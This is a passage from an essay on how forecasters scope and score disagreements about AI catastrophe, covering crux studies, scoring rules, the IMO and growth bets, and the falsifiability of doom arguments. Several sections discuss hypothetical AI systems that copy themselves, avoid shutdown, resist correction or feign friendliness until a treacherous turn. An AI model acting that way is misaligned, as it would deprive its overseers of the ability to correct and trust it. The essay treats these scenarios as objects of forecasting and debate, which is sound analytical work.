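H(25%) − [0.20 × H(6.2%) + 0.80 × H(29.7%)] = 0.2442 − 0.2315 = 0.0127

An infallible oracle who told them whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.2442 of their uncertainty. Resolving this crux would remove about 5% of it on average. The average is low because the event that would cut their estimate by three quarters has only a one-in-five chance of happening. If it doesn't happen, their estimate rises from 25% to 29.7%, which is closer to an even chance, so they end up slightly more uncertain than before.

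The example is typical of the best questions the project found. The question most informative to each person was worth 5.3% as much as an oracle to the median concerned participant and 9.5% as much to the median sceptic.

A question can be interesting and still have no value of this kind, because its answer would not change people's estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues report that one sceptic saw a 75% chance that an AI system would be able to assemble a detailed model car by 2030, but put the risk of catastrophe at 1.1% whether or not that happened. Six of the project's questions had no value for the median person in either group. These included three that people argue about: whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030, whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

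### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The study's other measure, *value of discrimination*, is how much less two people can expect to disagree once they know the answer to a question. In an ideal case, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, which Alice gives a 1% chance and Bob a 44% chance. Their disagreement will almost disappear in 2030, when they find out.

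The project found nothing that good. Its best shared crux was about METR, an organisation that tests whether leading AI systems could be dangerous. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, all without human help. The median concerned participant thought this had a 25% chance of happening, and the median sceptic 1%. The study works through the numbers for one typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

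| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The study combines their two forecasts by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a 22.2% chance of a yes. Their expected gap after the answer is then

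0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7

That is one percentage point less than before, or about 4.5% of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35%, because they again use logarithms to measure disagreement.

A yes would drive Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. A no would bring them closer by making Yael less worried, but even if they both knew today that the answer would be no, about 85% of their disagreement would remain.

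Neither of them expects the answer to change their estimate on average. If Yael uses her own 31.5% for the chance of a yes, her expected estimate after the answer is 22.9%, the same as it is now. The gap is expected to shrink only because the reassuring answer is more likely under the combined forecast than under Yael's. So a question can close a large gap only if two people disagree strongly about the answer and mostly agree about what it would mean. The groups disagreed strongly about the answer to the METR question, but they also disagreed about what it would mean. If METR did find those abilities, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 25% and the median sceptic at 1%.

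The Institute's summary suggests that there probably can't be a question that would close most of a large gap, because people who had one would already disagree less. Alice and Bob are a counterexample, but such questions may be rare for AI, since many things could happen between 2030 and 2100. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect to move. By the 1/k rule, someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't coherently give themselves more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Several cruxes together might close more of the gap than any one of them, but the organisers didn't ask how people would react to combinations.

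All these figures depend on people correctly predicting their own reactions, and there is some evidence that they can't. For one question, participants estimated the chance of catastrophe if AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned participants' median estimate was 37% when they spent ten minutes on it, but 17% when they spent about an hour on a later version, which is lower than their estimate without any such disasters. One of them answered 90% and another 6%. It is reasonable to think that two disasters would prove the danger, or that they would finally get governments to act. But a median that changes this much after an hour's thought isn't a firm basis for ranking questions.

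### Waiting for one's friends to change their minds

Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, the most informative one for each group was about the opinions of people like themselves. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Soares, Ngo and Shah, would say that their estimates of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. One sceptic said that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, and that if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them when they changed their minds.

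The question about researchers' opinions was therefore the clearest example of one that would increase disagreement. By the study's estimate, the answer would widen the gap between a typical pair by about 10%. The halving probably won't happen, and if it doesn't, the concerned person will become a little more worried while the sceptic's view won't change.

Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would be more likely to treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that surprising evidence had turned up than to simply believe whatever their friends believe. That is a sensible way to respond to evidence one hasn't seen, but it makes for an unhelpful crux because it doesn't tell anyone what the evidence would be. It also can't work for everyone at once, because if every superforecaster is waiting for the median superforecaster to become alarmed, none of them will change their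 mind first.

Someone who finds that their best crux is their friends' opinion has still learned something about their own belief. The result weakly supports Nielsen's suspicion about the influence of friends. These questions did better than the rest, but to the typical member of each group they were worth only 1% to 2% as much as an oracle.

### The same worry on a different calendar

A third explanation was that the groups had different expectations about the long run. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But the sceptics thought that a few important tasks might still need people, that robots would lag behind, and that people might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

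The organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. The set included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale, all because of AI. The medians were:

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
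| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up exactly because the organisers took each median separately.) On these numbers, much of the disagreement is about when AI will go badly wrong. Several sceptics objected to being thought unconcerned, and one said that for sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk". The agreement in the last row means less than it seems to, because the row covers outcomes as different as extinction and widespread misery, and because nobody has a record of forecasting events centuries ahead.

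Participants also disagreed about whether the same event would be good or bad news. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and every sceptic gave it a lower chance than every concerned participant. But when the organisers asked what such growth would mean for the risk of catastrophe, the answers didn't divide by group. Ten people said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such fast growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

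### Questions that people read differently

Some of the apparent disagreement may come from how the project defined an existential catastrophe. It had to be either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A commenter on the Institute's summary said that this covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers they were worried about. In some of the others, AI systems seize power and kill a great many people but keep some alive, while the economy they control grows enormously. The definition excludes these outcomes, even though humans have lost their future.

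The Institute replied that advisers on the concerned side had approved the definition, and that it had struggled to write clear rules for vaguer outcomes such as a permanent dystopia. It had also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic said 1%. The sceptics' figure is about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe, so the definition affected their estimates, but it doesn't explain most of the gap between the two groups.

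It matters more for another of the study's results. The organisers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The same commenter asked whether this would include people choosing to follow trustworthy AI advisers, or gradually turning themselves into machines. The Institute agreed that the question was "highly imperfect". The two groups may have had different events in mind, which would explain some of the 405-year gap.

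Even the best shared crux has this problem. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post asked what it would mean for an AI to avoid being switched off. The AI might only have to rent space from several cloud companies, so that another copy could start when one went down. Or it might have to break into secure computing centres, which the commenter thought would be much harder than anything else in the question. A forecaster who pictures the first version should give a higher probability that the answer will be yes, and should probably be less alarmed if it is.

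Participants who discussed the METR question also disagreed about what a yes would mean. Some concerned people would be reassured if testers could catch such abilities in time.

The METR question and most of the others run until the end of 2030. A few could get a yes before then, but a no usually has to wait for the deadline, so the early results will contain a misleading number of yeses. The top cruxes also depend on what particular people conclude or say. An alarming incident wouldn't resolve the METR question until METR or a similar group concluded that models had all three abilities. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a version of the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025, five years before those deadlines, as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Its subtitle refers only to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, whereas the original's referred to its "potential and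 pitfalls".

### Different ideas of good evidence

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about much more than AI. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group often started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. For the sceptics, it was that AI would end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than they are.

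Each side also thought the other's prediction needed too many things to happen. Sceptics counted the steps to extinction, such as a superintelligence being built, turning hostile and managing to kill everyone. Concerned participants counted the steps to survival, as Soares had done in his exchange with Carlsmith. The sceptics left this argument out of their summaries, which suggests they may have understood the concerned group's individual points better than its overall view of the problem.

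It is less clear that these are differences in worldview. One commenter pointed out that the concerned group might trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, and so could be making an exception for an idea they were attached to. Another suggested that their position forces them to argue this way, because someone who predicts that the future will differ from the past has to explain why and can't simply point to precedent. The project's results can't show which explanation is right, because its questions were almost entirely about AI. The organisers could have found out more by asking both groups about an unrelated topic, such as a disputed economic forecast, and seeing whether the same people trusted theory.

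Commenters also disagreed about what the sceptics' resistance shows. One superforecaster argued that if a long argument fails to persuade careful people who have spent hours on it, its supporters should trust it less. A participant in the project replied that the organisers had picked these people because they were sceptical, so the group was not a random sample. That reply is fair, but it applies equally to the concerned group, who heard the best counterarguments for eight weeks and still put the risk at 20%.

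### Trees of questions

Another of the Institute's methods, the conditional tree, addresses one of the gaps in this project. Experts start from a distant outcome, such as an AI catastrophe by 2100, and look for the earlier event that would be most informative about it. They then ask what they would most want to know next if that event happened, or if it didn't.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert puts the risk at 10%. They think there is a 30% chance that evaluators will find models capable of surviving on their own by 2030. They put the risk at 20% if that happens and about 5.7% if it doesn't. If evaluators do find such models, the most important question might be whether governments agree on enforceable limits by 2040. The expert gives this a 50% chance and puts the risk at 8% with limits and 32% without. If evaluators don't find such models, limits might hardly matter, and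 the expert would rather know whether progress in AI has stalled. A flat list of cruxes leaves this out, because it gives each question one score regardless of how earlier questions were resolved.

In a later 2024 report on the method, the Institute described interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would affect their view of the risk. The average question that resolved by 2030 was about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This result is a good reason to ask experts what would change their minds before writing questions. But only eight people made the comparison, and if the popular questions provide very little information, the new ones may still not provide much.

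### Opponents who list what they agree on

Opponents can write down everything they agree on and see what disagreements remain, instead of searching for cruxes. Narayanan and Kapoor did this in 2025 with several *AI 2027* authors, in a joint statement for the magazine *Asterisk*. The two camps agreed that most existing AI benchmarks (standard tests of ability) would probably soon be too easy to tell good models apart, and that AI might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't be in charge of critical systems, and that governments should watch for any company secretly using AI to speed up its AI research.

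Both sides expected models to master the benchmarks, so full marks on another one isn't evidence for either side. People in both camps can work for the same transparency rules before they know who is right about the future. In the Institute's project, forecasts of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than a hundred, yet one sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

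The statement also helps locate the disagreement. Both sides said that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that is far more capable than today's in all areas. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. So they largely agree about what such a system would mean but disagree about whether it is coming soon, much as Alice and Bob disagreed about economic growth. Whether strong AGI arrives soon could therefore be a far better crux than any the 22 participants found, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone will be able to say, even afterwards, that AGI has arrived. Until the two sides agree on how to recognise it, they could both see the same system and each still believe the other was wrong.

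## Turning a claim into a prediction that can be scored

People can't settle an argument about when AGI will arrive unless they agree in advance on what would count as AGI. Forecasters call this *operationalisation*, which means rewriting a vague claim as a question that can be clearly answered. They choose something observable and a deadline, say which evidence counts, and name someone to judge it. Then each person gives a probability.

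### A dated version of "it will turn on us"

One way to operationalise the alarmed intuition is to ask whether a system that seemed safe in testing will later resist correction:

> Before 1 January 2031, will an AI system that came out after 2026 and passed its developer's safety tests stop its operators from shutting it down or correcting it for at least seven days?

The answer is yes if the developer or a government testing body publishes a report that this happened, and no otherwise. If the report is unclear, three judges decide. Each side picks one, and those two pick the third. Suppose the alarmed person says 20% and the sceptic says 2%.

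This question leaves out a lot of the original worry. The intuition was partly about what the system wants, but the question covers only what it does, so a yes wouldn't show whether the system had been pretending. A cunning system would also wait until nobody could ever stop it, so if its operators regained control on the eighth day, it may have acted too early. So someone who believes in the strictest form of the treacherous turn might give this question a lower probability than someone who just thinks AI is unreliable.

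Setting a deadline leaves out even more of the intuition, which is about what powerful systems will do whenever they arrive. Someone who expects them in 2045 can give a 1% probability for an earlier deadline and still be very alarmed. The forecast period could instead begin at a milestone, such as an AI first running a large company without help, but then the question might stay open for decades.

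The question is resolved by reports of the event, so it resolves to "no" if a company hides an incident. It also resolves to "no" if a system holds out for only six days. If judges have to decide the outcome, forecasters must also guess how strict they will be. The probabilities don't include forecasters' reasons either. Two sceptics may both say 2%, one because they expect AI to stay weak and the other because they expect developers to catch every fault.

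A question can also ask about something much closer to the feared outcome. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a 0.5% chance of an "unrecoverable loss of control" by the end of that year. She meant a population of AI systems operating outside any human control that could withstand even a highly coordinated US military effort to destroy or recapture it. But it would be hard to confirm this until the military had tried and failed, and few people would care about scoring forecasts by then.

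### Scoring a probability

If someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, they weren't necessarily wrong, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known, and the average grade over many questions shows who forecasts well.

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

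The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

log₂ p if the event happened, log₂ (1 − p) if it didn't

These scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. They are measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A forecast of 20% scores −0.32 bits if the event doesn't happen and −2.32 bits if it does.

Under both rules, forecasters get their best expected score by saying what they really believe. Suppose someone believes the probability is q but states p. Their expected Brier score is

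q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Suppose a forecaster believes a claim has probability q of being true and reports probability p. Their expected Brier score, where lower is better, is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). They can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p = q. Their expected logarithmic score is q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is highest when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which again gives p = q.

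Other reasonable-looking formulas reward exaggeration. If the penalty were simply the distance between p and o, someone who believed an event had a 20% chance would expect a penalty of 0.32 for forecasting 20% and only 0.20 for forecasting 0%. A prize for the best score in a tournament can also encourage exaggeration, because bold forecasters are more likely to finish first, as well as last.

Brier and logarithmic scores differ most on rare events. If a catastrophe happens, someone who said 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.998 and someone who said 1% gets almost the same, 0.980, but their logarithmic scores differ by 3.3 bits. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, their logarithmic scores differ by only 0.013 bits. People can score forecasts of extinction only if it doesn't happen, so even logarithmic scores would barely distinguish these two forecasters.

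### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose objection Wei Dai passed on, argued about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected a fairly smooth change, with very fast economic growth along the way. Yudkowsky thought the world could end without that much warning. He named several events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including a four-year doubling of the world economy before the world ends and a single AI model that costs $10 trillion to train. They wanted a prediction that would resolve sooner, and settled on one about school mathematics.

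The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the most prestigious mathematics competition for school pupils. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day to solve them. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, set out the terms. He gave less than 8% to an AI built before the contest winning gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and less than 4% to one solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% to gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They weren't playing for money. The winner would get "epistemic credit", calculated from the ratio of the probabilities they had given to the outcome:

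- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would get log₂ (0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would get log₂ (0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits, or about an eighth of a bit.

This is the difference between their logarithmic scores. Yudkowsky stood to gain more because both men thought gold was unlikely, but he gave it the higher probability.

Christiano at first said that an observer who trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold, or Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if there was none. A reader objected that this was far too strong and would have used a factor of more like 1.05 for a Yudkowsky win, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano agreed that his version was unreasonable as advice to observers and moved it to a footnote. He said the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of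 Yudkowsky's, while people want to know which of them has the better model of AI. He thought it would be reasonable for observers not to update much either way.

Neither man could expect to gain much even by his own estimate. Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits, and Yudkowsky's was about 0.05. An observer would need around a hundred independent bets like this to go from trusting them equally to favouring one by 20 to 1. Christiano wanted more bets, but they had only this one.

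He also said in advance that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful very abruptly, from 30% to 50%. Carlsmith's coherence rule implies that four years without a gold should have lowered the 25% to about 23.7%.

### What happened in July 2025

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its experimental language model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems. Each model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. The IMO's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI hadn't taken part officially, and said in its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), that three former medallists had graded the proofs.

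The mathematician Terence Tao urged caution about such results. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes him as saying that a team of human contestants would do far better if they had days for each problem or if their leader could submit only the best of six attempts. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company hadn't disclosed beforehand.

Christiano appears to have conceded. A market on the bet at the prediction site Manifold would resolve yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved yes "with Paul confirming". Because one acknowledgement was enough, this doesn't establish that Yudkowsky also accepted the result as settling the bet, though he had little reason to dispute a result in his favor. Before the contest, he wrote on Manifold that he expected the two of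 them to work out how the bet had settled from their own viewpoints.

The wording had already caused disagreement by then. Yudkowsky had written about the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", whereas Christiano required an AI built before the contest. In Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, traders argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving the 2024 problems if it hadn't seen them before. Christiano eventually told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

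Another condition would have reversed the result. The official IMO Grand Challenge, which they had started from, required the AI to be open source before the contest. In 2021 Yudkowsky called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said he was predicting the capability instead. This was wise, because neither company had released its model. A separate Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, resolved no in July 2025.

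*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says the outcome was not "super clear cut", because Christiano had given only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved it. That forecast did well, but Yudkowsky had never given a competing number, so Christiano's forecast could not be compared with one of his.

### What the medals showed

Before the contest, the research organisation Epoch AI tried in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) to separate results that would only generate hype from results that would show something new. Its assessment afterwards, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. Chen gave ratings of 5 to 25 to the five problems the models solved and 50 to the sixth, a level he calls "brutal". Only one earlier contest since 2000 had five or more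 problems rated 25 or lower.

AI had already solved problems rated above 25. In May 2025, Google announced that one of its models had solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and its specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 from the 2024 IMO. So five of the problems in the 2025 contest were no harder than those AI could already solve, and the other was much harder than any it had solved. Epoch AI did credit the new models with greater reliability, since they had only one submission per problem and their five proofs had no logical gaps.

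Christiano had foreseen something like this in 2022, when he wrote that an AI with four contests to try would quite likely get an easy set of problems, and that this accounted for most of his probability of a gold. He was more confident that the hardest problems, especially the unusual ones, would be very difficult for machines. That held until just after his deadline, when several AI systems got perfect scores in July 2026.

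Yudkowsky still deserved his bit, because the bet compared the medals with what two people believed in 2021, whereas Epoch AI compared them with what AI could do two months earlier. Someone who had said 8% should have been surprised several times before July 2025, and the last step was small because so many others had come before it.

A bigger problem is that the question had little to do with the original argument. One commenter on Christiano's post said that by that point they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were". Christiano had already explained that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the bet was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. It couldn't test his faith in extending trends, because there was hardly any trend to extend, or whether progress is smooth in crowded fields,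 because few people had invested in this one. He thought plenty of other questions would bear on those things, but he and Yudkowsky couldn't find one on which they disagreed.

Yudkowsky and Christiano needed a clear question that would resolve soon and on which they gave different answers. The Olympiad met these requirements, but it captured little of their argument about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano usefully wrote down beforehand what each result would and wouldn't change. Otherwise, it would have been easy in 2025 to claim that the gold medal vindicated Yudkowsky's whole view of AI, or that it was irrelevant to that view.

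### Betting on the end of the world

Money might make people more careful than credit for being right does, but nobody could collect on winning a bet that AI will kill everyone. One way around this is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose the sceptic gives the alarmed person $100 in 2026, to be repaid with extra in 2040 if humanity has survived. If both can earn 5% a year on their money, $100 grows to $198 by 2040. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% will want at least $200 back. An alarmed person who puts it at 30% should be willing to promise up to $283, because they see a 30% chance of never having to repay it.

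So any repayment between $200 and $283 seems to suit both of them. But if the alarmed person can borrow from a bank at 5%, they will owe only $198 in 2040, and they won't have to repay the bank if the apocalypse comes first, either. A reader who offered Cotra up to $10,000 in bets against short timelines raised this difficulty, asking whether any bet would be good for both of them given that Cotra could take out loans. The sceptic also has to trust the alarmed person to save for the repayment, even though that person expects to be dead by then.

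People can instead bet on something they expect to happen before the catastrophe. When Yudkowsky brought up the doubling of the world economy, Christiano proposed a bet on growth. He gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with real growth above 10% a year, as long as both of them felt that automation had caused it. Yudkowsky would win when the end looked too close to allow four such years, for example if growth jumped from under 10% one year to 50% the next. Christiano found this unsatisfying because Yudkowsky would get paid only right before the end. The bet was also easier for Christiano to win than a bet on the original claim would have been, because four years of 10% growth make the economy about 46% bigger, while doubling it in four years takes about 19% a year.

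In August 2026, five people agreed on much more precise terms, recorded in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The first three win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted American economic output per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest figure from any quarter at least a year earlier, so a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count.

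The parties tried to anticipate every argument. They named the official data series, said what to do if growth came out between 14.5% and 15.5%, and adjusted the stakes for inflation. If the government starts counting AI systems as part of the population, the parties will still divide by the number of humans. A neutral arbiter will settle anything ambiguous, but the parties haven't chosen one yet and nobody has set money aside, so the bet relies on their honour until early 2034.

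If fast growth occurs, the bet settles immediately, so the winners don't have to wait to see what AI does next. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity of his choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. The bet drops Christiano's condition about automation, so growth of 15% from any cause would count, despite the bet's title. Dropping the condition makes the bet much easier to judge and probably matters little otherwise, since it is hard to think of another cause that could produce so much growth by 2033.

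At odds of 4 to 1, the bet breaks even if the probability of fast growth is 20%. Anyone betting on fast growth to make money should think the probability is higher than that, and anyone betting against it should think it is lower. The bet doesn't show whether MacAskill's figure is 25% or 90%, but a scored forecast would.

The bet is a good way to put a date on the sceptics' premise that adoption will be slow. A 15% jump in output per person would make that premise very hard to defend. If there is no such jump, the premise gains some support for the period up to 2033, but the rest of their argument gains none. Even Yudkowsky could take Moll's side, since he doubts that such growth has to come before AI kills everyone. If an AI killed everyone in 2030 without a boom first, the fast-growth side would still not have met its condition.

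### An easy task and a hard one

People can also make many small predictions instead of one large bet. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra chose five kinds of task and, for each, described one that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of 2026 and a harder one that she gave about 20%. A single threshold shows only whether progress got past it, while a pair shows roughly how far she expected AI to get. If her probabilities were right, about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones should come true. She published her own review in Planned Obsolescence that August:

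| Area | Task at 80% | August 2026 | Task at 20% | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
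| Making games | Make a visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably done | Make one clearly better than a game she admires | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 IMO problem | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The IMO result was easy to judge, but several others weren't. Cotra got a lot of help with the scoring from two AI models, Fable and Sol, which disagreed about the birthday party. Fable's assessment was that an AI had probably organised one somewhere without anyone documenting it. Cotra leaned towards Sol's assessment that this probably hadn't happened, but called it unclear. The prediction about the paper was hard to judge because AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write it up. She had mainly been thinking of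 the mathematics, so she considered the prediction "beaten in spirit".

These rulings could change her score a lot. If the party and the short video are ruled yes, the paper is ruled no, and the rest stay as they are, she will have been on the right side of 50% every time, with an average Brier score of 0.04. If all three go the other way, her score will be 0.22, only slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% to everything.

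The wording also shifted slightly. In January, the harder gaming task was to match a top player of *Slay the Spire 2*, with some time to learn the game. In August, Cotra quoted it as matching a top player who had been playing for 50 hours. AI fell well short of both versions, so the change didn't affect the verdict, but it might have if the result had been closer.

Numerical questions avoid some of these disputes, but the numbers can be hard to measure. METR's "time horizon" is the length of programming task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the best AI completes about half the time. Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, which already looked too low by early March. But she had noted in January that METR would have to write new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, which would change the mix of tasks behind the number. Measurement was also a problem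 for her 2025 forecast that AI companies' revenue would roughly triple. The official answer was nearly sevenfold, but a friend who looked into it thought the starting figure was too low. With his figure, the increase was a bit less than fivefold.

Cotra thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She didn't think this meant she should automatically raise her probabilities for extreme outcomes, such as the 0.5% she had given to loss of control, because she had chosen the tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. AI companies took about a year to go from solving five Olympiad problems to solving six. AI is still a long way from managing the wedding, which a couple could easily judge a success or a failure but which is hard to score precisely.

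## Whether a theory of catastrophe must predict anything sooner

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could be wrong about all of Cotra's tasks and still expect it, because the theory doesn't predict when AI will be able to do things like organise a wedding. Critics often call such a theory unfalsifiable. They may mean that no possible observation would count against it, that nobody can test it before the catastrophe, or that its supporters adjust it whenever something surprises them. One of these complaints can be true of a theory even if the others aren't.

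The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a theory is scientific if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan would refute it. The claim "Somewhere there is a black swan" fails the test, because however many white swans people observe, there could still be a black one elsewhere. Black swans do exist, so a claim can be unfalsifiable and still be true.

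The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a falsifiable claim. It is false if somebody builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods and people are still thriving a century later. Testing it in advance is much harder, since anyone who runs the decisive experiment will die if the theory is right. Whether Yudkowsky and Soares have adjusted their theory is a question about their conduct, which can be answered by comparing what they said before an event with what they said afterwards.

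A Bayesian can count evidence against a theory even if the theory rules nothing out. The theory becomes less probable whenever an observation was more likely under its rival, and this can go on for years without any observation contradicting it.

### The charge against the book

The fullest version of the complaint comes from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by saying that their critics think this work will destroy the world. So they have a stake in the answer, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. It goes roughly like this:

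1. The book makes a claim about current training methods, which is that they produce AIs with preferences very different from ours. Once such AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.
2. A claim about current methods should have support from current models.
3. The book offers almost none, and the misbehaviour listed in its online supplement looks human rather than alien.
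4. Current models are mostly friendly, which the book dismisses as weak evidence.
5. Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee these models, and then said that their theory had been compatible with them all along.
6. So the theory only explains things after they happen.

Barnett and colleagues want the theory to have passed some test on weaker systems first. They agree that asking for a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. They complain that instead of such a test, the main chapter on misalignment has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth, and more than 1,400 words about an invented company and its AI, Mink.

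The step about friendly models is the weakest. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training. Barnett and colleagues say the theory "would most naturally predict" that models would plot to kill everyone in such situations, but that users rarely, if ever, catch one doing so. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't predict open plotting by weak systems. S.K., who answered the essay line by line on LessWrong, pointed out that no existing model could take over or survive without humans, so it would gain nothing by trying. Bostrom had already described this defence, as the treacherous turn, in 2014, years before ChatGPT.

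The book's supplement calls language models "noisy sources of evidence" because companies trained them over and over until they said they were friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would make a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office a suspected poisoner. But we trust the colleague because we know of many people who have shared cookies and hardly any who poisoned them. Nobody has repeatedly adjusted the colleague's brain to produce this behavior, either. If a company would have kept training its model until it sounded friendly, whatever its goals, then its friendly talk has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But the critics are right that such talk doesn't support hidden hostility any more than it supports kindness, so anyone who believes in the hostility needs other evidence.

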